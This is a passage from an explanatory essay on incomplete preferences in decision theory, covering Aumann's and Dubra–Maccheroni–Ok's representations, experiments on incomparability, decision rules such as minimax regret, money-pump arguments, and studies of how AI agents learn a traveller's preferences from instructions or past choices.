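Utility theory can work without the completeness axiom. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because it was hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons are so hypothetical or complicated that a person can't give an honest answer, and he doubted that it was rational to force one. Critics reply that the person still has to act, and that choosing without a ranking can leave her worse off by her own standards.

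Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which A has a higher expected utility than B whenever the person prefers A to B. But A can also have the higher expected utility when she has no preference between them, so a higher expected utility alone doesn't show that she prefers A. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions.

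In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represent the gaps explicitly by using a set of utility functions. They keep transitivity and independence, strengthen continuity slightly, and drop completeness. They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that:

A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

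Here E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A under the function u. This *multi-utility representation* allows for three cases besides a preference for B:

- She prefers A if every function ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher.
- She is indifferent if every function gives A and B the same expected utility.
- A and B are incomparable if at least one function ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher.

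If the set contains a single function, the third case can't occur, and the result is ordinary expected utility.

The same construction works with value functions. Suppose the traveller is sure about her weights for price (100 points) and time (80 points), but would accept any weight from 60 to 120 points for emissions. The set then contains one value function for every weight in that range, and checking the two ends is enough.

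| Comparison | Advantage of the first trip at 60 points | Advantage at 120 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flight and flight with a stop | €93 | €93 | Prefers the fast flight |
| Fast flight and train | €128 | −€64 | Incomparable |
| Flight with a stop and train | €35 | −€157 | Incomparable |

A €5 discount on the fast flight changes its advantage over the train to €133 at one end and −€59 at the other. The functions still rank the two options differently, as in the small-improvement test. The traveller prefers the flight only if its fare falls to €176 or less, and the train only if the flight costs €368 or more.

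The table also shows that incomparability isn't transitive. She can't compare either flight with the train, but she prefers the fast flight to the flight with a stop. If she were indifferent between the train and each flight, she would also have to be indifferent between the two flights.

Broome's point about boundaries applies here too. Few people could explain why a weight of 120 points is acceptable and one of 121 isn't, so the set replaces one number of doubtful precision with two. The set is still more accurate than a single weight, which would hide the disagreement.

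### No preference, or not enough questions?

A planner can also end up with the same set because it hasn't asked enough questions. The traveller may have an exact weight of 85 points, while the planner knows only that it lies between 60 and 120. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish the two cases as "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". More questions will narrow the range if the planner merely lacks knowledge, but if the traveller has no ranking, she will keep answering "I can't say" or make up answers to finish the interview.

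Even when a planner knows the exact probabilities, it may not know enough about a traveler's preferences to rank all her options. For example, it may know only that she prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to being stranded overnight.

| Connection | On time | Late | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 70% | 0% | 30% |

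The second connection is better than the first under any utility function with this ranking, because it gives her a higher chance of arriving on time and a lower chance of being stranded. The third has the highest chance of both, so the planner can't rank it against either of the others, though the traveller might be able to immediately.

Other methods build incomparability into the preference itself. In *outranking* methods, which the French operations researcher Bernard Roy pioneered, one option counts as at least as good as another if enough attributes favour it and it isn't far worse on any of them. Say two attributes out of three are enough, and 400 kg of extra CO2 is too much. The fast flight beats the train on price and time, but it emits too much extra CO2 to count as at least as good. The train wins on only one attribute, so it doesn't count as at least as good as the flight either.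 The two trips are incomparable even though the planner has all the information the method requires.

Cailloux and Destercke show that this distinction affects what a planner can infer. Suppose the planner learns that this traveller prefers nothing on the list to the train. If she ranks all the trips without ties, but the planner doesn't fully know her ranking, it can conclude that she prefers the train to both flights. If some trips may be incomparable for her, it can conclude only that she doesn't prefer either flight to the train.

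### Letting people avoid the choice

Most surveys can't detect incomparability because they make people choose one of the alternatives and don't let them answer that the alternatives are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. Forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Adding an "equally good" button wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who can't compare the alternatives might press it for lack of a better answer.

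The simplest remedy is to offer "I cannot compare them" as an answer. In *When Conflict Induces the Expression of Incomplete Preferences* (2012), Stéphane Deparis and colleagues studied how people behave when they can give this answer. The title refers to the idea that people express incomparability when the attributes conflict. A planner could easily adopt this method. But if nothing depends on the answer, people can use it to skip a comparison that they could make with some effort.

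In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone a decision until a later session for a small fee. Someone who prefers one option, or is indifferent between the two, has no obvious reason to pay for a delay. Participants did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

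However, people may also pay to keep their options open. The traveller might delay her booking because she expects to learn whether her meeting will move, even if she has a clear preference now. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) lists four other explanations for postponed choices: unstable preferences, a liking for flexibility, a liking for randomizing, and the cost of learning what one wants.

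In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who did defer departed from utility maximization mainly because they sometimes hesitated, and less because their choices conflicted. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard model did. This suggests that forcing people to choose can create some of the inconsistency researchers observe. But the people who had to choose also seemed to learn their preferences during the experiment, so some gaps in preferences may have been temporary.

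### Choosing both

Another approach is to let people choose several options. In an experiment in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people in St Andrews saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, cafés, a bookshop and restaurants. They could pick as many pairs as they liked from each menu. At the end, the computer selected one menu at random, and the person received a pair of cards from it.

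The payment rules discouraged careless answers. Someone who had picked only part of the menu made a final choice from all of it, but lost £1.20 of a £2.40 payment if she chose something she hadn't picked before. Someone who had picked everything got a random pair and kept the full £2.40. A person with a clear favourite therefore had a reason not to pick everything, while an indifferent person lost nothing by doing so.

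When there were only two options, people chose both 16% of the time, and 71% of participants chose every option on a menu at least once. The standard model, with ties allowed, described 100 of the 138 participants reasonably well, meaning that removing at most 15 of a person's 50 choices made the rest consistent. For 83 of those 100, the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie.

Gerasimou designed the experiment to reveal indifference and assumed that people maximize utility, so the 16% isn't a measure of incomparability. But someone who can't compare two pairs might also choose both, since she has no reason to exclude either. There are some signs of this. People took longer when they chose both (7.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8), and those who chose more options were less consistent. Gerasimou notes that the extra time could just come from ticking a second box.

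Adding £1 to one of the pairs would help separate the two groups. An indifferent person should then pick only the improved pair, while someone who can't compare them might still pick both. Gerasimou's later paper, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, instead combined multiple choices with both forced and free choice to tell indifference from indecisiveness.

### Leaving it to chance

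A person who can't rank two options may be willing to let a coin decide. In 2017, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times in a row and told them that the questions were repeated. Many people still gave different answers, especially to hard questions. They were unlikely to have forgotten their last answer, so they seem to have varied it on purpose. In a later study, Agranov and Ortoleva let people explicitly randomize between lotteries and other rewards, and many did so over wide ranges of value.

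Wanting to mix two options doesn't prove that someone lacks a preference between them. An indifferent person doesn't mind a coin toss. Another person may prefer a mixture to either option, as an investor may prefer holding two stocks to holding one. Economists call these preferences *convex*, and they can be complete. Agranov and Ortoleva accept both convexity and incompleteness as explanations of the wide ranges they found.

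Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomising. They offered participants a bet on a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colours was unknown and a lottery with known odds, and recorded when participants randomised between them and what they would pay to be able to do so. Someone who likes randomising should be willing to pay something, so they took a price of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts.

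Halevy and colleagues go further by looking for answers that no reasonable complete preference could explain. Their participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they stated what known chance of winning the same prize they valued equally, as either a single number or a range. If the known chance they were offered fell within their range, a coin toss decided whether they got that chance or the bet.

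Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. The contradiction appears at a known chance of 54%:

1. She accepts a coin toss between the left bet and the 54% chance, though she could have had the 54% chance for certain.
2. She does the same for the right bet.
3. If her preferences are complete and convex, an even mixture of these two coin tosses must also be at least as good to her as the 54% chance.
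4. One of the two bets always wins, so an even mixture of the bets wins half the time. Combining that with the 54% chance gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 54% = 52%.

She would therefore have to consider a 52% chance at least as good as a 54% chance of the same prize. She avoids this contradiction if she can't rank the bets against chances between 45% and 55%.

Many answers in the experiment fitted ordinary expected utility, but many of the rest didn't fit even very general models of complete and convex preferences. Participants usually took longer in the rounds where they gave ranges, which suggests that they weren't just careless. This is probably the cleanest evidence that some people can't rank some options, but it concerns beliefs. Everyone in the experiment wanted the prize and was unsure only which shape was larger, whereas the traveller knows the fares and the emissions but is unsure how much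 they matter to her.

The evidence on mixing also conflicts. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations and found that stochastic choice, meaning choice with a random element, accounted for most mixing. Convex and incomplete preferences explained only a small share of the observations.

### What reversals can and can't show

A different kind of test looks for gaps in ordinary choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide money among three accounts. Only one account would pay out. People knew that one particular account had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but they didn't know the exact chances for the other two. Prices changed between decisions, so each person's choices could conflict in many ways.

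Dembo and colleagues looked for two kinds of conflict between a person's choices. In a *pairwise reversal*, a person chooses X when she could have had Y for less, and on another occasion chooses Y when she could have afforded X. Someone who always follows one complete preference can't do this, so the researchers read such reversals as signs of incompleteness. The second kind is a longer cycle of choices that contains no pairwise reversal. Such cycles are compatible with completeness, and the researchers attribute them to intransitivity.

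Only 20 people (13%) had no conflicts. Everyone else had at least one pairwise reversal, and the median across all participants was 4. Only 25 people (16%) also had longer cycles that didn't contain a pairwise reversal. The conflicts were mostly small. For the median person, reducing each budget by 3.6% in the analysis was enough to remove them. Results were very similar in a comparison group of 168 people who knew all the odds, so uncertainty about the odds doesn't seem to have caused the conflicts.

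The reversals show incompleteness only if the person made no mistakes and her preferences didn't change during the session. Someone with a complete ranking who sometimes makes mistakes would produce the same pattern. The experiment also never let anyone say that two divisions of the money were incomparable. It is good evidence against people having complete preferences and following them without error, but weak evidence about whether the preferences are incomplete or people make errors in following them.

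Cailloux and Destercke propose a definition of preference that makes the second assumption unnecessary. On their definition, a person prefers A to B only if she feels intuitively drawn to A at least as much as to B, and this stays true over a reasonable time and when irrelevant things change. A change is irrelevant if it doesn't alter the model's description of the options. Completeness then requires a person's answers to be stable, and researchers can test whether they are.

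Cailloux and Destercke base their argument on systematic shifts, such as the difference between choosing and matching in the beach study. They don't rely on random variation, since a model can treat that as noise around a complete ranking. If the form of the question determines which clean-up programme a person favours, she has no preference between the programmes in their sense.

The small-improvement test can separate two failures. One traveller may say every time that she can't rank the train and the flight, while another may give a firm answer each time that reverses when the question is asked in a different form.

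| Traveller | €5 off the flight | The same question next week | A different form of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes the flight | Equally good | Equally good |
| Cannot rank them | Still can't rank them | Still can't rank them | Still can't rank them |
| Answer depends on the question | Usually keeps her answer | Same answer | May reverse it |
| Answer changes over time | Usually keeps her answer | May reverse it | Same answer on the same day |

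Only the indifferent traveller satisfies Cailloux and Destercke's definition, which does not distinguish among the other three. Halevy and colleagues, by contrast, treat unstable preferences as an alternative explanation that they must rule out before concluding that preferences are incomplete.

The practical advantage of the broad definition is that it identifies every answer that depends on wording or on the day, without anyone having to work out why the traveller's answer varies. A planner can't safely rely on such an answer, whatever the reason. But the definition isn't enough to decide what the planner should do next. Showing the traveller both answers, or asking her again on the day of booking, may help if her answers conflict, but neither would help if she has already thought it through and can't rank the two trips.

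## How can a planner act on incomplete preferences?

A traveller who can't rank the train and the fast flight still has to get to her meeting. Her planner can pick a ticket by some rule, ask her another question, or let her choose. In each case it must distinguish the comparisons her answers settle from those they leave open. A single set of weights doesn't show this difference, because it ranks every pair of options.

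### Keeping every weight that fits

The planner can keep every set of weights that her answers allow instead of choosing one. Price still gets 100 points and time 80, but emissions can get anything from 60 to 130. One trip is *necessarily preferred* to another if it scores at least as high under every allowed set of weights, and *possibly preferred* if it does so under at least one. The fast flight is €93 better than the flight with a stop whatever weight emissions get, so it is necessarily preferred. Compared with the train, the fast flight is €128 better if emissions get 60 points and €96 worse if they get 130, so each is possibly preferred to the other.

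A planner can sometimes find a necessary preference without knowing any weights. Suppose the traveller says that, at a fare of €200, she would rather spend 13 hours and emit 50 kg of CO2 than spend 9 hours and emit 450 kg. If her trade-off between time and CO2 doesn't depend on the fare, the same preference holds when both trips cost €320. Cailloux and Destercke give a similar example and credit the general method to Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński.

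*Preference programming* methods work with such sets of weights ("programming" here means mathematical optimisation). They let people give ranges, rankings or rough multiples when they can't give exact numbers. Most such statements become linear inequalities, so software can quickly check whether one trip beats another under all the weights that satisfy them. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews these methods.

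Vague statements can be enough to rule out a trip. The fast flight costs €40 more than the flight with a stop and saves five hours, so it is better if the traveller values an hour at more than €8, which is the same as giving the whole swing in time more than 24 points. If the traveller says only that time counts at least a quarter as much as price, the planner can discard the flight with a stop. Salo and Hämäläinen think preference programming is particularly useful for cutting a long list of options to a few that deserve closer attention.

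Her statements can also contradict each other. If she says that emissions deserve 60 to 90 points and then chooses the train over the fast flight, a choice that implies at least 100, no weight fits both answers. The planner can ask her to withdraw one of them, or prevent the conflict by telling her beforehand which answers would be consistent. Software can find the smallest set of statements to delete, but Salo and Hämäläinen warn that these may be the ones she is surest of. The method of Escamocher and colleagues tolerates a few contradicted answers, so none has to be deleted.

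### Leaving trips unranked by design

Roy's outranking methods, such as ELECTRE III, leave some trips unranked by design. With the limits from the previous section (at least as good on two attributes out of three, and a veto at 400 kg of extra CO2), neither flight can be ranked against the train. The two flights rank as equal because they have the same emissions, so each is at least as good as the other on two attributes. The additive formula puts the fast flight €93 ahead because it includes the size of the five-hour difference, whereas outranking only counts attributes unless a veto applies. The designer could add a veto for trips that take five hours longer, and the fast flight would then rank above the slower one.

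Counting the attributes on which one option beats another can also produce cycles. For example, three options might score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) on three attributes. The first beats the second on two attributes, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Refusing to rank an option above another when it trails by 2 on any attribute breaks this cycle, but leaves all three options unranked.

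Outranking suits a traveller who thinks in terms of limits, since she doesn't have to say how many euros would make up for 400 kg of CO2. But the results depend heavily on where she sets the limits. If she raised the veto to 450 kg, the fast flight would beat the train outright. When the method leaves two trips unranked, the planner still has to decide which ticket to buy.

### Choosing from what is left

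Suppose the planner has only the fast flight and the train left and can't ask any more questions. It could use *minimax regret*. A trip's regret at a given weight is how far it scores below the best trip, and the method picks the trip whose largest regret under any allowed weight is smallest. The flight's regret is largest at 130 points, where it scores 0.611 and the train 0.688, a regret of 0.077. The train's regret is largest at 60 points, where it scores 0.597 and the flight 0.731, a regret of 0.133, so the planner books the flight.

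This choice comes from the rule, because the traveller's answers don't favour either trip. Two travellers with exact weights of 70 and 125 points could both honestly answer "between 60 and 130", and a planner following the rule would book the flight for both, leaving the second €80 worse off than on the train.

The result can depend on the unit the planner uses to measure regret. If the range were 60 to 150 points, the flight's greatest regret would be 0.121 and the train's 0.133, so the planner would still book the flight. Measured in euros, the flight's greatest regret would be €160 and the train's €128, so the planner would book the train. The two measures differ because a score is divided by the total number of points, which rises with the weight on emissions.

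Suppose the planner finds a third trip, a flight on a newer aircraft that costs €290, takes 4 hours and emits 375 kg. If the range is again 60 to 130 points, no trip beats any other under every weight in that range.

| Rule | Fast flight | Newer aircraft | Train | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score (maximax) | 0.731 | 0.716 | 0.688 | Fast flight |
| Highest guaranteed score (maximin) | 0.611 | 0.633 | 0.597 | Newer aircraft |
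| Smallest greatest regret | 0.077 | 0.055 | 0.133 | Newer aircraft |
| Highest average score | 0.666 | 0.671 | 0.647 | Newer aircraft |
| Best under the largest share of weights | 33% | 29% | 37% | Train |

The last two rules assume that every weight in the range is equally likely. Although all five rules use the same answers, each of the three tickets is picked by at least one rule.

Before the newer aircraft appeared, the last rule would have picked the fast flight, which was best under 57% of the weights. The new flight replaced the fast flight as the best option under a larger share of the weights than it replaced the train, so the rule now picks the train. Salo and Hämäläinen show that adding an option can change minimax regret's choice too. In their example, two options score (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3) on two attributes, and nothing is known about the weights. Their greatest regrets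 are 0.2 and 0.3, so the rule picks the first. Adding a third option that scores (0.8, 0.1) raises the first option's regret to 0.4 and leaves the second's at 0.3, so the rule now picks the second. Salo and Hämäläinen advise against using regret to make the final choice if such reversals are unacceptable, but still consider it useful for deciding whether to ask more questions.

Maximax, maximin and rules that use the middle of the range of possible scores evaluate each option separately, so a new option can't reverse the order of two others. But Salo and Hämäläinen show that when two options are equally good, maximax is more likely to pick the one the planner knows less about, because its highest possible score is further above its true score. They recommend investigating all the options and weights equally thoroughly.

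In simulations, rules based on the middle of the range lost the least value on average. Salo and Hämäläinen suspect this is because the simulated ranges extended equally far above and below the true weight, which a real person's range may not do. The middle of the traveller's range is 95 points, which puts the fast flight €16 ahead of the train. If she had set the upper limit at 145 instead of 130, the middle would put the train €8 ahead.

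The least demanding rule lets the planner pick any trip that no other single trip beats at every weight. This can allow a trip that is never the best. If the flight on the newer aircraft cost €310, the fast flight would beat it at weights below about 117 points and the train would beat it at weights above about 96, so at least one of them would always be better. The rule would still allow it because neither beats it at every weight, and minimax regret would choose it, with a maximum regret of 0.071. A stricter rule allows only trips that are best under at least one possible weight. Cailloux and Destercke attribute the version of this rule for uncertain probabilities to Isaac Levi.

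Whether the compromise is sensible depends on why the range is wide. If the traveller has an exact weight that the planner doesn't know, the compromise limits how much she can lose. If she has no exact weight, the planner has no true value to miss, so the case for minimising regret is much weaker.

The planner could also toss a coin, but this leads to an odd result. Suppose the only alternative to the fast flight and the train is to go part of the way by each, for €290, 8.5 hours and 250 kg. This mixed trip is the average of the other two, except that it costs €10 more. If the planner ranks gambles by their average score, tossing a coin between the flight and the train is €10 better than the mixed trip under every weight. Yet the traveller can't rank either the flight or the train against the mixed trip, so whichever way the coin lands, she gets a trip she doesn't prefer to the mixed one.

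*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that when preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes are incomplete, the independence axiom, which expected utility relies on, conflicts with negative dominance. Negative dominance is the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A designer who scores gambles with a set of utility functions therefore has to give up negative dominance.

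### When another question is worth asking

If every emissions weight from 60 to 130 points is equally likely, the fast flight is the wrong choice 43% of the time, and when it is wrong, the average loss is €48. A question that revealed the right choice would therefore be worth about €21, or three-quarters of an hour at the traveller's price for time. A simpler test uses the greatest regret, which is the most a wrong choice could cost her, here €96. If it were €5, the planner could stop asking questions without estimating any probabilities.

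A rough answer is often enough. Salo and Hämäläinen model this with a continuous range of options, from the best on one attribute to the best on another. Suppose the first attribute's true weight is twice the second's, but the planner knows only that it is larger. Under maximax, the planner picks the option that is best on the first attribute, and their formula gives a loss of 0.079. If the person then says that the first attribute counts at most three times as much, the loss falls to 0.007. An exact answer could reduce the loss by at most another 0.007, so it is better to stop with a range if precision takes much effort. With only two or three trips, the loss shrinks less smoothly, because it changes only when an answer changes which ticket the planner picks.

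The planner should first look up any freely available information, such as the train fare, and ask the traveller only if the choice is still open. If the train costs more than €416, the fast flight is better under every allowed weight, so the planner doesn't need to ask her.

Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, built a planner that decides during a task whether to ask users about their preferences. Their main example is a robot tour guide that doesn't know whether a visitor likes outdoor, educational or social activities. A visit to the pub might be worth 40 points to someone who likes social activities and 20 to someone who doesn't. Asking has a cost, like any other action, and the plan is a tree that branches on the visitor's answer. The planner looks for the tree with the highest total points over all types of visitor, after subtracting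 the costs.

Lindsay and colleagues' first formulation gave the planner no reason to ask about a visitor's tastes. The underlying software treated an unknown answer as something it could choose, so it could plan a pub visit first and assume afterwards that the visitor liked social activities. They fixed this by giving each activity an average or minimum value until the planner knew the visitor's tastes, which made asking worthwhile.

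In four simulated tasks, asking reduced the total cost of this planner's plans by 6.6% to 9.9%, compared with a planner that could not ask and used average values throughout. The reduction was larger when the planner could ask at any time (9.4% in the rover task, for example) than when it had to wait for a suitable moment (6.7%). Very small problems gave the planner no opportunity to adapt the plan, and on very large ones the software sometimes failed to find a plan that achieved anything.

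The users were all simulated, had definite tastes and always answered correctly, so we can learn little from the results about someone who can't rank her options. For her, the €21 figure is too high, because it was calculated as if a question could reveal an exact weight. If she repeats "somewhere between 60 and 130" after thinking about it, asking her again has little value.

The planner can then ask her to choose, provided the ticket will still be available when she replies. It should show her the two remaining trips and tell her that the train is better if avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth more than €0.80 to her. If she just picks one, the planner should buy it but leave the range unchanged, since choosing a ticket doesn't mean she has settled on a weight.

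### Swapping tickets in a circle

Choices that are reasonable one at a time can add up to a loss. Suppose the planner holds a refundable ticket for the fast flight at €240 and treats any swap between unranked trips as acceptable. It swaps the flight for the train at €320, then later swaps the train for the same flight, which now costs €260. The traveller can't rank the train against the flight at either fare, so neither swap goes against her preferences. But she ends up paying €20 more for the flight she started with, which is worse under every weight.

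If only the flight's fare rises, the losses are limited, because above €368 the train is better under every weight. If both fares rise by €20 each time round, the planner can keep swapping and losing money indefinitely.

Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses it to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The two swaps together break this rule, so at least one must be irrational. He argues that the second is rational, because the €240 ticket is gone by then and a choice should depend only on what is still available. The first swap must therefore be the mistake, and a careful planner should keep the flight.

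The simple pump doesn't prove much by itself, because nothing forces the planner to make the second swap, and caution avoids the loss. Gustafsson's stronger argument turns that caution against the planner. Suppose it holds the €240 ticket and knows that it will get four offers, each of which comes only if it refuses the one before:

| Offer | Ticket if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same flight for €260 |
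| 2 | The same flight for €280 |
| 3 | The train for €320 |
| 4 | The train for €340 |

If it refuses all four, it keeps the flight at €240. A planner that reasons backwards from the last offer gets a different result:

1. At offer 4, it can't rank the €340 train against the €240 flight, so it might take either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave it with the train for €340, and can't lead to anything the traveller prefers to the train for €320. The cautious choice is to accept.
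3. At offer 2, it is effectively choosing between the €280 flight and the €320 train. It can't rank them, so it might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with the €280 flight, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the €260 flight. The cautious choice is to accept.

The planner pays €20 more for a seat it already had. Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational, because rational preferences shouldn't force anyone into such a loss in any possible situation. He doesn't claim that the situation is likely, but a designer has reason to care how often it happens. Changing fares make the simple circle far more likely than the sequence of four offers.

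A planner can avoid both pumps by remembering the options it has given up and never choosing anything worse than one of them. This policy is the main reply to such pumps in the debate that includes *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post about whether capable AI agents must maximise expected utility. If the planner has swapped the €240 flight for the train, it will refuse to buy the flight back at €260. In the sequence of four offers, it can't accept the €340 train after refusing it at €320, or the €280 flight after refusing it at €260. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and it ends up with either the €240 flight or the €320 train.

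Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless you come to prefer something else. He accepts that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but doubts that it does. When the planner gets the fourth offer, the €320 train has gone. He regards that lost opportunity as a sunk cost and asks why it should count against the €340 train. This objection has less force for software, because a designer can build in the policy without claiming that everyone is rationally required to follow it.

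The policy also hardly ever goes against the traveller's preferences. Suppose trips A and B are both available and she prefers A. If A is worse than something the planner gave up, B must be too, so the policy never rules out A while allowing B. The exception is when the policy rules out every available trip. If the railway cancels the train and only the €260 flight is left, a planner that applied the policy strictly would leave her at home. In such cases, the planner needs permission to buy the best trip still available.

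Even with that exception, the policy has drawbacks. The planner must record the price and terms of every offer it refused. Its behaviour also depends on the order of the offers. After swapping the €240 flight for the train, it will turn down the same flight at €245, although the traveller can't rank that flight against the train. A planner that started with the train and swapped it for the flight would refuse to go back if the train's fare rose by €5. So two travellers who gave identical answers can end up with different tickets. The longer each planner trades, the more it acts as though its user had complete preferences that she never expressed.

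A simpler policy is to swap only when the traveller prefers the new trip to the one she holds. Each swap is then an improvement, so the planner can't return to a trip it has given up, and it needs to remember only the current ticket. The drawback is that when two trips are unranked, the planner keeps whichever it happened to book first.

The record of refused offers can also go out of date. Suppose the planner turned down the €240 flight in favour of the train last week, and her meeting has since moved to the early morning. The flight may now be well worth €260 to her, but the planner will refuse to buy it if it compares that price with last week's fare. The planner has to clear the record whenever her circumstances change.

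## How well can people tell an AI agent what they want?

So far the traveller has answered questions that a designer wrote. With an AI agent built on a language model, she will probably just type a sentence or two, such as "get me to Thursday's meeting, not too expensive, and I'd rather not fly". In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. The agent could instead learn from her past choices, and Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to compare the two methods.

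### Instructions or past choices

The 267 participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries with money prizes. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look at their earlier choices while writing. Their pay could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang used to test the agents.

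For each person, one agent got only the 13 earlier choices and another got only the written instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the agent had | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small, less than half a question out of 13. Collecting choices also takes little effort, and two choices from the harder questions did as well as the instructions on average. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices matched 75%, so Claude seems to have used them about as well as possible.

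Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Their best evidence is that instructions written by Claude, which averaged 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's own, closed the gap. Instructions can therefore convey the information, but Claude worked from the 13 choices, so this doesn't show that people could have written such instructions themselves. The other evidence is weaker. The two sets of predictions agreed more often when a person's instructions resembled Claude's, but the resemblance explained only about 2% of the variation.

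The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own, at 71%. GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it used instructions Claude wrote, so the quality of the writing seems to have mattered more than which model read it.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices didn't fit expected utility. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, which shouldn't change the preference under expected utility. The first 13 choices could reveal up to four reversals like this. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals, but each reversal lowered the match by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. A preference that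 doesn't fit a simple formula may also be harder to describe.

### Choosing the right agent

Participants also decided which of the two agents would act for them. In an earlier version of the paper, with 147 participants, 59% picked the agent that had their choices. In the full sample, 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among people for whom one agent did better, only 56% picked that one, which is not significantly more than chance. Always picking the agent that had their choices would have been right for about 62% of them.

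This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks. The two agents made different predictions on only about a quarter of the questions, roughly three per person, so luck often decided which agent counted as better. Even someone who knew exactly how well she had described herself would often have picked the wrong one. Still, a designer can't assume users will know which source of information suits them.

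Giving the agent both the instructions and the choices doesn't solve the problem. When the two pointed to different lotteries, the agent followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. The match rates imply that the choices were right in about 57% of the conflicts when the agent ran on Claude. In the earlier version of the paper, the agent with both did significantly worse than the one with choices alone.

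### What lotteries leave out

Participants in the experiment presumably all wanted more money, so they only had to convey how they felt about risk, and the new lotteries resembled the old ones. Ethical criteria often vary between people and apply to situations unlike those in their past choices. If the traveller has never encountered a strike, no number of past bookings will show the agent that she refuses to cross picket lines, but she could tell it so in one written sentence.

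The test also favours choices, because it scores both agents on how well they predict further choices of the same kind. It is less clear that this standard is right for an ethical criterion. Suppose the traveller writes that she wants to cut her emissions, but has flown on nine of her last ten trips. An agent that learned from her bookings would probably predict the next one correctly and keep her flying. She may have written what sounded responsible, or she may want help flying less. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research, since the person's true preference is unclear. If the lottery results carried over to trips, her ticket could depend on which company's model the agent uses.

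An agent could reasonably learn frequent trade-offs, such as price against time, from people's choices, and learn rules and how to handle rare situations from their instructions. It could then ask about conflicts between the two. No one in this experiment had such a rule to communicate, so we can't infer from it how well people would state one. The agent still couldn't tell from the traveller's sentence about picket lines whether a replacement bus counts.

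### Preferences that a question can't reach

Both methods assume that the person has a preference to communicate. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents wrongly treat every user as an expert. Someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if she doesn't know that depth affects which ground she can walk on safely.

Their model, COPREF, sorts the features of a product into three types, taken from the economics of consumer information:

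- *Search features* are ones the person already has a view on, such as price. A question is enough.
- *Experience features* are ones she can judge only after seeing examples.
- *Credence features* require knowledge she doesn't have, such as the difference between two fabrics. The agent has to explain them first.

For the traveller, the fare might be a search feature, the layout of a sleeping compartment an experience feature, and how an airline calculates emissions a credence feature. In the model, she starts with preferences about a few features and gains a preference about another whenever the agent uses the right kind of message. At the end, she judges the options only on the features she has preferences about.

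Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone. However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success. They didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later, and in their model a preference never changes once someone has formed it.

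### Five turns of shopping

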